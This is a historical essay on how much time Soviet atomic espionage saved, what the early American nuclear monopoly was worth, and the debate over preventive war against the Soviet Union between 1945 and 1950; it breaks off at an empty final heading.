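Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had chosen the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Even with that design, the work took years. The government ordered the bomb in June 1946. In February 1948 it had to postpone the deadline, and in its decree it blamed the novelty of the weapon and unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. According to Shamberg, Khariton's design bureau fixed the mass of the plutonium charge only in July 1948, after experiments of its own, and solved the last design problems by January 1949. It then tested the device and its parts until August.

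This is evidence that espionage saved at least some design time. The team took two and a half years to finish the design even though it already knew the outline, and it would very probably have taken longer if it had needed to discover the outline first.

The same scientists also had their own design, and they began experiments on it in the spring of 1948. A year later four of them, including Zeldovich, reported that their calculations and experiments showed it was better than the American one. The Soviet Union tested it in 1951. It weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was about twice as powerful. Copying the American design brought the first Soviet bomb forward but delayed this better one. Khariton and a colleague later wrote that the decision to use the American scheme first had forced them to slow down work on their own design.

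### Two tracks and one test

The making of the fissile material and the design of the bomb went on side by side, and the test had to wait for whichever finished last. In symbols, if M is the date when the plutonium is ready and D the date when the design is ready, the test comes at

T = the later of M and D.

The time saved by espionage is T without the spies minus T with them, which was August 1949.

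The plutonium seems to have taken longer than the bomb design. Holloway's dates for the second and third bombs' worth of plutonium are about eight weeks apart. At that rate, the plutonium for RDS-1 is unlikely to have been ready long before the test, while the main design problems had been solved by January 1949. The table uses August 1949 as the date for the plutonium and shows what would have happened under different assumptions about a project without spies.

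| Assumption | Plutonium ready | Design ready | Test | Time saved by espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, with espionage | August 1949 | January 1949 | August 1949 | – |
| Soviet scientists need until 1951 for their own design | August 1949 | August 1951 | August 1951 | Two years |
| They need until 1950 | August 1949 | August 1950 | August 1950 | One year |
| They finish just as the plutonium arrives | August 1949 | August 1949 | August 1949 | None |
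| Both the plutonium and the design take until 1950 | August 1950 | August 1950 | August 1950 | One year |

If Soviet scientists could have had their own design ready by August 1949, the spies would have saved them seven months of design work without making the test any earlier, because the design would have had to wait for the plutonium. The time saved on the design and the time saved on the plutonium also can't be added together. In the last row, espionage saves a year on the plutonium and at least a year on the design, but the test comes only one year sooner.

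The checks were laborious, as Gordin says, but if the design team was going to wait for plutonium anyway, some of the time spent on them did not delay the project.

### Is 1951 the right date for a bomb without spies?

The estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union two years rests mainly on the bomb its scientists designed themselves and tested in 1951. It assumes they could not have built their own bomb any sooner, but they probably could have. The same people were working on the copy of the American bomb and put their own design aside for it. After the copy worked in August 1949, the next bomb was less urgent. Their design was also more ambitious than a first bomb needed to be. Scientists who feared Beria and had to produce something quickly might well have settled for a heavier, less efficient device in 1950.

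The 1951 design was Soviet in its details, but its makers already knew from the spies that plutonium required implosion. They had also built RDS-1, set up workshops for its parts, and measured a real explosion. A team without this knowledge and experience might instead have needed until after 1951.

I estimate from the dates below that, without espionage, Soviet scientists would have discovered in 1947 or 1948 that a gun bomb would not work with plutonium. The stray neutrons come from spontaneous fission, in which nuclei split without a neutron striking them. Holloway says that the information about plutonium was entirely new to Soviet scientists, who had no samples to measure. The effect is strong in plutonium from a reactor, and they had no reactor until the end of 1946. They might then have found it quickly, since two Soviet physicists, Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered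 spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, and Flerov was working on the bomb.

If work on implosion had started then and gone as fast as it did with the American design, it would have finished between mid-1949 and mid-1951. Without that design, the work would probably have gone more slowly.

The Soviet Union also had a fallback in the gun bomb, which is much easier to design than an implosion bomb. Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun bomb if the country had obtained highly enriched uranium earlier. The enrichment plants began to deliver in 1951, so even a team that never mastered implosion might have had a bomb that year or the next. This separately supports the dates in Carnegie Quarterly, but this evidence is uncertain too. Fuchs had helped with enrichment as well, and without him it might have come later. But a government that depended on enrichment would have put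 more people and money into it.

Gordin's point about uncertainty can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Soviet scientists had tried an untested design of their own in August 1949, that it had one chance in three of failing, and that a failure would have taken a year to fix. The average delay from that risk would be four months. The risk was real because there was no plutonium for a second attempt until November. Using a design that had already worked at Nagasaki removed most of that risk.

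### What else speeded up the project

Several other things helped the Soviet project, and most of them would have helped it without any spies. After Hiroshima, Soviet scientists knew that an atomic bomb could be built. According to Gordin, the Americans had worked until about 1943 without being sure of that. Soviet scientists learned little from this about how to build a bomb, but it made spending a fortune on one far easier to justify.

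On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It was supposed to contain only information that a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself within one to two years. That standard still allowed the release of information that could save a rival time. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel" (quoted by Schweber and colleagues).

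The Soviet government translated the Smyth Report and distributed it widely. Engineers and factory workers who would never see a stolen document could learn from it what kinds of plant the project needed and the order of the processes. Soviet scientists could also learn from the gaps, since a subject the Americans had carefully left out was probably important. The report may have been more useful than the spies for building the industry. But it did not explain implosion, so it could not replace what Fuchs and Hall had passed on about the bomb itself.

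German specialists helped mainly with materials. About 200 came to the Soviet Union after the war, and by the end of 1948 there were about 300. Many worked at two institutes near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Gordin describes the Germans as a backup team working on their own bomb in case the Soviet scientists failed. Schweber and colleagues say they worked on many aspects of the plutonium design. But Shamberg says they had no part in designing or building the weapons. His account seems more reliable, because he lists the tasks that the Special Committee gave each group in September 1945. Those tasks covered enrichment, heavy water, uranium metal and measuring equipment, but not the bomb's design. Holloway also places the Germans mainly in enrichment.

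RDS-1, the bomb tested in 1949, used plutonium, and enrichment contributed nothing to it. So the German who mattered most to it was probably Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist born in St Petersburg, who helped a plant near Moscow produce pure uranium metal for the reactors. After the test he became the only German to be made a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour.

Stalin's decision to put the bomb first probably sped up the project more than espionage did. Moscow had excellent intelligence from the autumn of 1941, yet the project stayed small until Hiroshima. Stalin then told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. As The New York Review of Books pointed out, the crash programme then took four years, about as long as the Manhattan Project had needed from its start to the Trinity test. But the Soviet Union was doing the work in a ruined country, with a much smaller industrial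 base and, at the start, hardly any uranium, so the similar timelines don't show that the spies helped little.

Without the spies, the Soviet project would still have had the Smyth Report, the German uranium and Stalin's orders, so it would still have moved fast. A delay until 1952 therefore looks too long, unless the discovery about plutonium had come late or the plants that made the fissile material had fallen well behind. For the delay to be only a few months, Soviet scientists would have had to discover the need for implosion and master it almost as quickly as they copied it. Dean had little evidence for his estimate of one to two years, but it fits what later came out of the Soviet archives better than either extreme. Without espionage, the American monopoly would probably have lasted until the second half of 1950 or some time in 1951.

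## What did the monopoly gain the United States?

If espionage shortened the American monopoly by a year or two, how much the United States lost depends on how useful the monopoly was. The only country with atomic bombs might expect to do better in negotiations and to deter its rivals from using force. In the early years, though, the United States had very few bombs and could not deliver them quickly.

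### Bombs and bombers

Few people in the American government or armed forces knew how many bombs the country had, according to Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* (2019), a chapter of his book *Tempting Fate*. The totals from 1949 onwards stayed secret until the US Department of Energy released them in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, gives higher figures in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*.

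The two series probably count at different times of year. NRDC's figures appear to be for the end of December. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle 2026), an essay on Truman's monopoly, puts the stock at barely fifty in June 1948, which matches the department's figure for that year. If the department's other figures are also for midsummer, the two series fit together well, with 50 bombs in mid-1948, 110 at the end of that year, 170 in mid-1949 and 235 at the end of 1949. The United States would then have had about 190 bombs when the Soviet Union tested RDS-1. Only the department's figure for 1945 does not fit, since no bomb existed before July.

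The number of aircraft is less certain. Until mid-1948 only the B-29 could carry the bomb, and most B-29s lacked the necessary modifications. Avey counts 30 to 35 modified aircraft between 1946 and mid-1948, all in one bomb group in New Mexico. Battle gives 22 for 1947, and USAF-SIG's *History of Strategic Air Command*, a less authoritative source, gives 27 for 1946. The January 1949 figure comes from a military history blog, Weapons and Warfare. The 1950 figure is much firmer because Strategic Air Command (1950), the air force's long-range bomber command, reported it to air force leaders at a conference.

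| Year | Bombs (US Department of Energy) | Bombs (NRDC) | Total yield in megatons (US Department of Energy) | Aircraft able to carry them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 | 27 to 35 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 | 22 to 35 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 | 30 to 35, until midsummer |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 | More than 120 in January |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 | 256 in April |

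These bombs were not ready for use. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held them, and USAF-SIG reports that in 1947 and 1948 the air force would have needed five or six days to collect them and fly to bases abroad. It needed those bases because a B-29 could not reach Soviet targets from the United States. In 1948 a team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble one bomb.

The crews also had trouble hitting anything. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and according to Avey no crew hit its target. Over 303 runs, half the simulated bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away. Strategic Air Command put the bomb's lethal radius at about 5,000 feet. If misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance r is

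1 − 0.5^((r/c)²),

where c is the distance within which half the bombs fall. With r at 5,000 feet and c at 10,100, the chance is about 16 per cent. By February 1950 the command reported an average error of 2,500 feet on a crew's first approach to a target, which would put more than nine bombs in ten within the lethal radius. But the crews had achieved this over American cities, with nobody shooting at them.

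### Why the bomb could not defend Europe

In March 1949 British planners thought the Western powers could muster about ten divisions against a Soviet attack. Avey puts Soviet strength at 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe, with another 135 to 140 at home. American intelligence estimated that a Soviet division had half to two-thirds of the fighting power of an American one. Even at the lower figure, the Soviet divisions already in Eastern Europe would have had more fighting power than the ten Western ones. According to a policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948, the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but Avey thinks the West still couldn't have defended Europe.

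American planners therefore expected to retreat first and bomb afterwards. They often did not know how many bombs they had. Their first joint plan, in 1946, called for 196 bombs when the country had nine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012). Trojan, the plan of early 1949, called for 133 bombs on 70 industrial centres, including eight bombs on Moscow. The first 25 would have fallen on the ninth day of the war, giving the Soviet army more than a week to advance.

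The US Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon what the atomic attack planned in Trojan would achieve. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb would reach its target. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They concluded that it would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. They also concluded that it would not seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle East.

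The bombs were meant for cities and factories, and destroying those would not immediately stop an army at the front, which fights at first with the fuel, ammunition and vehicles it already has. Harmon and colleagues expected fuel shortages to slow the Soviet forces later, but could not say when because they did not know how large the Soviet fuel reserves were. Bombing the troops would have required far more bombs, because a division spreads out over miles of country and the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions when the United States had 50 bombs.

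The committee still wanted to use the bomb early in a war because it saw no other quick way to seriously damage Soviet industry. Atomic bombing would have made a long war much worse for the Soviet Union, so Stalin had reason to fear such a war even if he expected his army to reach the Atlantic.

### London and Iran

The United States first tried to gain something from its monopoly at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. American officials hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. The US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket" unless Molotov stopped stalling. Battle treats this as a reckless threat, though it may have been a joke.

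It did not work. Molotov took a hard line to show that the bomb did not frighten the Soviet Union. Holloway cites a letter to Molotov and other colleagues that December in which Stalin called the policy "tenacity and steadfastness". When the foreign ministers met again in Moscow later that month, the Soviet Union kept its client governments in Romania and Bulgaria, agreeing only to add a few opposition politicians to them.

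Stalin was more careful about where he sent troops. On 16 August 1945 he asked Truman for an occupation zone in Japan, and Truman refused. On 27 August the Soviet command forbade any ship or aircraft to go towards Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island, to avoid conflict with its allies. The order came less than three weeks after the bombing of Nagasaki, but American forces were about to occupy Japan, and Stalin might have given way even without the bomb.

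In Iran, Soviet troops stayed past the agreed withdrawal date of 2 March 1946. The Iranian government appealed to the United States and the new United Nations, and the troops left by May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The Soviet evidence does not support an atomic threat either. In May 1946 Stalin wrote to the leader of the Soviet-backed regime in northern Iran that he was withdrawing because keeping troops there gave Britain and the United States an excuse to keep theirs in other countries. He did not mention the bomb, though he may have had reasons he did not want to admit to a client he was abandoning. Iran had also promised him an oil agreement. It later broke that promise, and he did not send the troops back.

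### What did Stalin fear?

Stalin took the bomb seriously in private, though he made light of it in public. He told an interviewer in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. But after Hiroshima he had told his scientists that the balance had been broken and that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". Andrei Gromyko, later foreign minister, recalled that the General Staff worried about what even 10 or 15 American bombs could do to Soviet cities.

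Soviet intelligence probably knew roughly how many bombs the United States had and that it planned to use them in a war. As a result, Stalin did not expect a sudden American attack, because the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. But he had no doubt that a war begun for some other reason would become an atomic one.

Holloway emphasises that this fear hardened Soviet diplomacy. If Stalin gave way, he would look weak and invite more pressure, so he hid his fear and conceded little. The bomb also made him cautious about using force, but in Holloway's view it made relations with the West worse than they would otherwise have been.

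Avey puts more weight than Holloway on Stalin's caution. He thinks the monopoly persuaded Stalin to apply pressure in limited ways and leave himself a way out. He disagrees with writers who say that the bomb hardly affected Stalin or even made him take more risks. He argues that they confuse stubbornness with readiness to fight. A government can refuse every demand in negotiations and still be careful not to start a war. Avey quotes Holloway's conclusion with approval, so the two differ mainly in emphasis.

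### The Berlin blockade

After the war the United States, Britain and France each occupied a zone of western Germany and a sector of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. In June 1948 they agreed to create a West German state and announced a new currency for their zones. The Soviet Union stopped road traffic to West Berlin on 19 June and rail and river traffic five days later. Stalin wanted to make the Western powers give up their plan for the new state or, failing that, leave Berlin.

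The monopoly did not prevent this. Stalin could have waited for his own bomb, which was then due by March 1949, but a West German state might have existed by that date. Soviet officials feared that West Germany's industry would strengthen a hostile bloc, and Stalin thought that outcome was worse than the risk of a confrontation.

In mid-July Truman announced that he was sending sixty B-29s to Britain. Holloway calls it the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in those years, a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if it had to. But the aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and the United States sent no bombs with them. Avey thinks Moscow probably knew this, and he finds no change in Soviet behaviour after the bombers arrived. The Soviet leadership seems to have been worried about an atomic attack before they were on their way, since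 it had approved new air defence forces, mainly for Moscow, on 30 June.

Soviet forces did less than they could have. They could have crippled the Western airlift to Berlin by jamming the radar that guided the aircraft, but Soviet officials kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed air traffic over the city. They also let food and coal into the Western sectors from the Soviet zone, and the Soviet army in Germany made no preparations for an attack.

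At first Stalin had little reason to escalate, because both sides doubted that an airlift could feed the city. His restraint in the following months is better evidence for Avey, because he left the airlift alone even as it was succeeding. In May 1949 he lifted the blockade in return for a meeting of foreign ministers. The Soviet Union confirmed Western access to Berlin at that meeting, and the creation of a West German state went ahead.

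Holloway's account fits the negotiations better than their result. In August 1948 Stalin would not lift the blockade in exchange for talks on the currency alone, and Molotov insisted that the Western powers postpone the new state. But the airlift's success eventually forced Stalin to concede a good deal, and the bomb probably helped deter him from stopping the airlift. Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American atomic response when making decisions about Berlin. They had other reasons to avoid a war with the United States, whose economy was almost three times as large as theirs and whose territory they could hardly attack. The bomb made such a war more frightening, but nobody can say how far Stalin would have gone without it.

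### NATO and the military budget

Some of the monopoly's benefits came from its effect on the Americans more than on Stalin. Holloway argues that the bomb gave them confidence and made them more willing to promise to defend other countries. In April 1949 they signed the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, although they had only about two divisions' worth of troops in Germany.

The monopoly also made a small army easier to accept, because atomic bombers cost much less than forces large enough to match the Soviet army. In 1948 Truman limited the next military budget to $15 billion, while the services asked for $29 billion. This saving was risky because, if war had come, the United States would have lacked the troops to hold Europe and, for most of the period, the bombs its plans required.

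### The advantage in August 1949

By the time the Soviet Union tested its bomb, the American position was improving fast. The stockpile had more than tripled in a year, whichever month the Department of Energy's figures refer to, and it grew another three-quarters by 1950. The number of aircraft able to carry the bombs rose from about 35 in mid-1948 to 256 in April 1950. By then Strategic Air Command had a plan to drop 70 bombs on 32 targets on the sixth day of a war, most of them within about four hours.

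The force still had serious weaknesses. It had enough information to attack only 60 of the 123 targets on its full list. It had no long-range fighters to protect the bombers, and the runways at three of its eight British bases were too short. Even so, it could now do in one night what would have been impossible at the start of the Berlin blockade.

The department counts 299 bombs in 1950 and 438 in 1951, when the monopoly would probably have ended without espionage. The totals might have been a little lower had the monopoly continued, since the Soviet test and the Korean War spurred the United States to build more. But the United States would still have had a far stronger force during the extra time than in 1946, and some Americans already wanted to attack while the advantage lasted. Avey quotes Stalin as saying after the test that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later,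 "we perhaps would have gotten it 'tested' against ourselves". Stalin could not have known whether the United States would have attacked, but the delay he named is close to the time the spies had probably saved him.

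## Who urged preventive war, and why was it not fought?

Stalin had some reason to think his country might have been attacked before it had a bomb. Between 1945 and 1950, several prominent people in Britain and the United States wanted to use or threaten to use atomic bombs against the Soviet Union before it grew too strong. Some wanted to give Moscow an ultimatum first, while others wanted to attack without offering terms. From August 1949, an attack risked atomic retaliation.

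| Who | When | Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell, British philosopher | 1945–48, under the monopoly | Ultimatum: accept international control or face war | His articles, speeches and letters |
| Winston Churchill, leader of the British opposition | 1946–48, under the monopoly | Ultimatum to withdraw from Eastern Europe; in two accounts, an attack | Other people's records of private talks |
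| Ralph Ofstie, US admiral | April 1948, under the monopoly | Attack | His memorandum |
| Francis Matthews, US Navy Secretary | August 1950, after it | War to force other countries to cooperate for peace | His public speech |
| Orvil Anderson, US Air Force general | September 1950, after it | Attack on Soviet atomic sites | His press interview |
| John von Neumann, mathematician | Usually dated to 1950, after it | Immediate attack | A remark known only at second hand |

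### Russell's ultimatum

Russell thought nearly all wars were wrong but a few were necessary, and he had opposed the First World War and supported the Second. After Hiroshima he argued that only a world government with its own armed forces could prevent a war that would destroy civilisation. He saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. In September 1945 he privately told a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

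A month later, he publicly proposed a milder plan in an article: the United States would lead a confederation of states and invite the Soviet Union to join. If Moscow still refused after time to consider, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, drew four conditions for such a war from the article. Peaceful persuasion had to have failed, the war had to be winnable without complete exhaustion and make later wars less likely, and the world government had to be democratic.

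In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Russell made acceptance of the plan his main demand. At first he expected the threat of war to work, telling the Royal Empire Society in December 1947 that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". By March 1948, after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he would not give an opinion either way. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected that war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but still thought it worthwhile.

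Perkins calls Russell's policy a conditional form of preventive war. The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, denies that it was preventive war, because Russell wanted the threat to make war unnecessary. Blitz compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession. The comparison works as long as the officer expects the suspect to confess. Russell later said that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". If he believed in May 1948 that Moscow would refuse, he was recommending a policy he expected to lead to war. Blitz attributes the letter's harsh tone partly to the Berlin blockade, but the full blockade began only in June.

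The best-known dispute is about a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948. He advised the West to strengthen its alliance until the Russians saw that they could not win a war. Answering a question afterwards, he said there were three alternatives if Soviet policy did not change: war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a much more destructive war after that, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, remembered this as a call for a nuclear attack. Sibthorp, who organised the talk, wrote in a letter, *Philosophic doubt* (1970), that Lawson's memory was "entirely correct".

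Within days of the talk, Russell (1948) denied in *Lord Russell's Address*, a letter to *The Times*, that he had urged immediate war. He said he had urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to make that clear to Moscow. The printed text of the talk supports him. But Russell doubted that Soviet policy would change, so his listeners could easily have come away with Lawson's impression.

Russell's later statements contradicted each other. In 1951 he admitted in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats would make the Russians accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". But in 1959 a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated one, and he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." When a reader pointed out the contradiction, Russell wrote in a letter, reprinted in The Spectator's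 *Philosophic doubt* (1970), that he had completely forgotten his earlier policy and had "no excuse to offer".

Russell can hardly have forgotten all of it, since he referred readers to his 1951 letter in his 1953 denial. Perkins suspects that he had forgotten only the letter to Marseille and later wanted to draw attention away from it. Blitz thinks he was worn down by critics who kept confusing a threat with an attack. On either account, his denials in the early 1950s were accurate if preventive war means an attack without terms, but misleading to anyone who used the phrase more broadly, as many people did. Bone, an editor of Russell's papers, records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn Russell's statements on "the desirability of a preventive war".

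### Churchill in private

Churchill was out of office from July 1945 to October 1951 and had no say over the bomb, but several people wrote down what he said about it in private. According to the Churchill Archive essay *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*, by the historian Kevin Ruane, Churchill wanted in November 1947 to tell Stalin to give up Eastern Europe or see Moscow and other cities destroyed. The Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, recorded this in his diary.

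The following April, Churchill said much the same to Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Under Secretary*, a personal letter to Washington, Douglas reported that Churchill wanted the Soviets to leave Berlin and withdraw to the Polish frontier, and that if they refused, "we will raze their cities". Churchill also told him that war would be certain once the Soviet Union had the bomb.

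In two other accounts, Churchill favoured an attack without an ultimatum. Maier (2014), in *Churchill urged US to ‘wipe out’ Moscow with A-bomb*, quotes Lord Moran, Churchill's doctor, who recalled him saying in 1946, "We ought not to wait until Russia is ready." Maier also found a December 1947 FBI report on a conversation that summer between Churchill and Styles Bridges, a Republican senator. According to Bridges, Churchill wanted the president to declare that Russia was endangering world peace and to attack it. He supposedly said that a bomb on the Kremlin would leave the rest of the country without direction and easy to handle.

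The FBI report is the weakest of these sources, because it is an agent's summary of what Senator Bridges remembered, and Bridges agreed with the views he attributed to Churchill. King and Douglas are better witnesses, since both wrote at the time. They describe an ultimatum, which is probably what Churchill usually had in mind, though he may have talked more wildly to his doctor.

Churchill was more careful in public. In October 1948 he told the Conservative Party conference that the West would get a better settlement if it made its "just demands" before the Russians had the bomb. *The Times* called this "dangerously simple". Unlike Russell, who wanted all countries to give up control of atomic weapons, Churchill said it would be "criminal madness" to hand atomic secrets to the United Nations.

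Churchill changed his mind after the Soviet test. In February 1950 he called for a summit meeting with Stalin. By 1954 he was worried that the United States might force a showdown, since Soviet bombers could reach London but not Washington. This fits his earlier reasoning, which had always depended on the Soviet Union having no bomb to retaliate with.

### Officers and officials in Washington

Some of the American advocates were closer to power. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the US Army officer and historian Gentile (2000) found that Admiral Ofstie strongly supported a preventive war fought mainly with atomic weapons in a secret memorandum of April 1948. General Anderson had already offered a justification for such a war in a 1947 official report on the air war against Japan. He argued that an enemy that built a force for America's "eventual destruction" had already committed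 an act of war, so destroying that force would be self-defence.

The final report on the 1946 US atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific used similar language. In December 1947 the evaluation board, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that the country had to revise its idea of aggression and be ready to attack before an enemy could do serious damage. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to Truman, they bracketed these paragraphs and told him that the decision was political. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, explained that the proposal would make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

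Gentile treats this as preventive war, but he uses the term broadly, to mean striking an enemy that seems to threaten an air attack. Much of what the board wanted was closer to pre-emption. But the difference disappears if building bombs counts as preparing to attack, and Anderson had argued something close to that.

The American war plans are also weaker evidence of support for preventive war than they look, because a plan to bomb early in a war doesn't necessarily propose starting one. Perkins says the Pentagon was advocating unconditional preventive war through secret plans such as Broiler and Trojan, which featured surprise nuclear attacks. In Gentile's account, such plans set out how to win a war with the Soviet Union, and preventive war never became official policy.

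The open calls for war came after the monopoly had ended, when American troops were already fighting in Korea. In August 1950 Matthews said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech within two days. Days later Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told an interviewer, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week," if given the order. The head of the air force, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post. Bernard Brodie, a leading writer on nuclear strategy, wrote to Anderson that the incident had put his opinion before the country more forcefully than anything else could have.

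Von Neumann's remark had no such consequences because it was not public at the time. Von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the implosion design, reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces the quotation to a 1957 *Life* magazine article, so it is weak evidence of his exact words, though nothing in it suggests an ultimatum.

### The argument for war

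Although the advocates wanted different things, they mostly relied on the same four premises:

1. The Soviet Union will get the bomb.
2. Once it has the bomb, it will be a mortal threat to the West.
3. The West can win a war now at a bearable cost.
4. There is no safer course.

Few people disputed that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb, but there was disagreement about when. American analysts expected it later than it came, so there still seemed to be time in 1947 or 1948 to try other policies. Russell demanded an agreement on international control because that might also have prevented a Soviet bomb.

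Whether a Soviet bomb would be a mortal threat depended on Stalin's character. Russell and Churchill both compared him to Hitler and argued that the 1930s had shown the danger of appeasement. George Kennan, an American diplomat and Soviet specialist, thought Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. In a 1947 article, he wrote that Soviet leaders believed communism would eventually win and so had no need to hurry. American studies in those years likewise predicted that Moscow would avoid a major war for some time, unless it miscalculated. Acting on the comparison with Hitler was also dangerous, because an attack would have given even a cautious Stalin every reason to fight.

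The weakest claim was that the West could win with bearable losses. Until 1948 the United States had too few bombs for even the attack its planners thought necessary. Harmon and colleagues estimated that the Trojan attack on 70 cities would cause up to 4 million casualties in addition to the dead, and disrupt the lives of most of the 28 million people in those cities. They also expected it to stiffen Soviet resistance, which counts against the claim that the country would be easy to handle after a bomb on the Kremlin. The Soviet army would also have overrun Western Europe early in the war, though protecting Western Europeans was one of the reasons for fighting it.

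Even victory might not have solved the problem. A defeated Soviet Union would still have had its physicists and uranium, so the victors would have needed to inspect or occupy a country that covered about a sixth of the world's land, possibly for decades. The first American war plan, in 1946, provided for an invasion of the Soviet Union after a long mobilisation, although planners hoped that atomic bombing would make this unnecessary.

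After August 1949, a preventive war also risked retaliation. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) pointed out that Anderson could bomb Soviet atomic factories but could hardly hope to find bombs already made and hidden. The magazine guessed that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 60, which was probably too high. At their late-1949 rate of one bomb's worth of plutonium every eight weeks, Soviet plants would have made enough for about six bombs by September 1950. But American leaders did not know this, and six bombs could still have destroyed several European cities.

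The last premise, that there was no safer course, left out containment, the policy of patiently resisting Soviet expansion without trying to overthrow the Soviet government. Kennan, who proposed it, also gave a good reason to avoid ultimatums, which is that a government that cares about its prestige may refuse to give in to a public threat even when giving in would be sensible. Stalin had reacted in much this way to American pressure at the London conference in 1945. Russell himself had suggested a safer alternative in October 1945, in the same article as his ultimatum, proposing that the United States could keep its monopoly and protect any country that agreed not to build its own bombs. Perkins sees this proposal as anticipating NATO.

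Put in symbols, the argument for war now is that

N < q × L,

where N is the cost of a war now, L is the cost of a later atomic war, and q is the chance that the later war happens if the West does nothing drastic. For an ultimatum, the condition is

(1 − p) × N < q × L,

where p is the chance that Moscow gives in. Suppose the later war would be five times as destructive as a war now. An attack now would then reduce the expected cost only if the chance of the later war was above 20 per cent. For an ultimatum with an even chance of success, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

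These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument appealed to people who, like Churchill, thought a later war nearly certain. The result depends heavily on q, which nobody could measure. Both formulas also assume that a war now, or a Soviet concession, would remove the later danger. The case would be weaker if the Soviet Union could rebuild or cheat.

### Why Washington refused

The fullest official answer came in April 1950 in NSC-68, a secret policy paper that called for large-scale rearmament but rejected going to war. NSC-68 acknowledged that the United States could strike a powerful atomic blow, but concluded that this would probably not make Moscow surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia.

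Its other reasons, which Blitz quotes at length, were moral and political. A surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans". They would probably support the war once it began, but responsibility for the attack would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just or that their government had honestly tried for peace. These doubts would be greater in Western Europe, particularly after Soviet occupiers had killed their most articulate opponents. It would then be hard to create a decent international order, and even victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological struggle.

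NSC-68 ruled out preventive war but left room for pre-emption, much as the Bikini board had wanted. It called for American forces to be ready to hit back as soon as the Soviet Union attacked and, if possible, before the Soviet blow had landed.

Truman was more blunt. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. He was writing several years later, and Gentile warns that his account makes the policy of 1945 to 1950 sound more like deterrence than it was. But Truman's actions were consistent with what he wrote, since he did not adopt the proposals that the Joint Chiefs had bracketed, and his government disowned Matthews.

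*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland scholar's study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argues that Americans' strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States did not fight a preventive war. This may be right, but it is hard to show because the practical objections were sufficient by themselves. Truman's military advisers never told him that such a war would be quick and easy, so he never had to choose between that prospect and his principles.

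### How close did it come?

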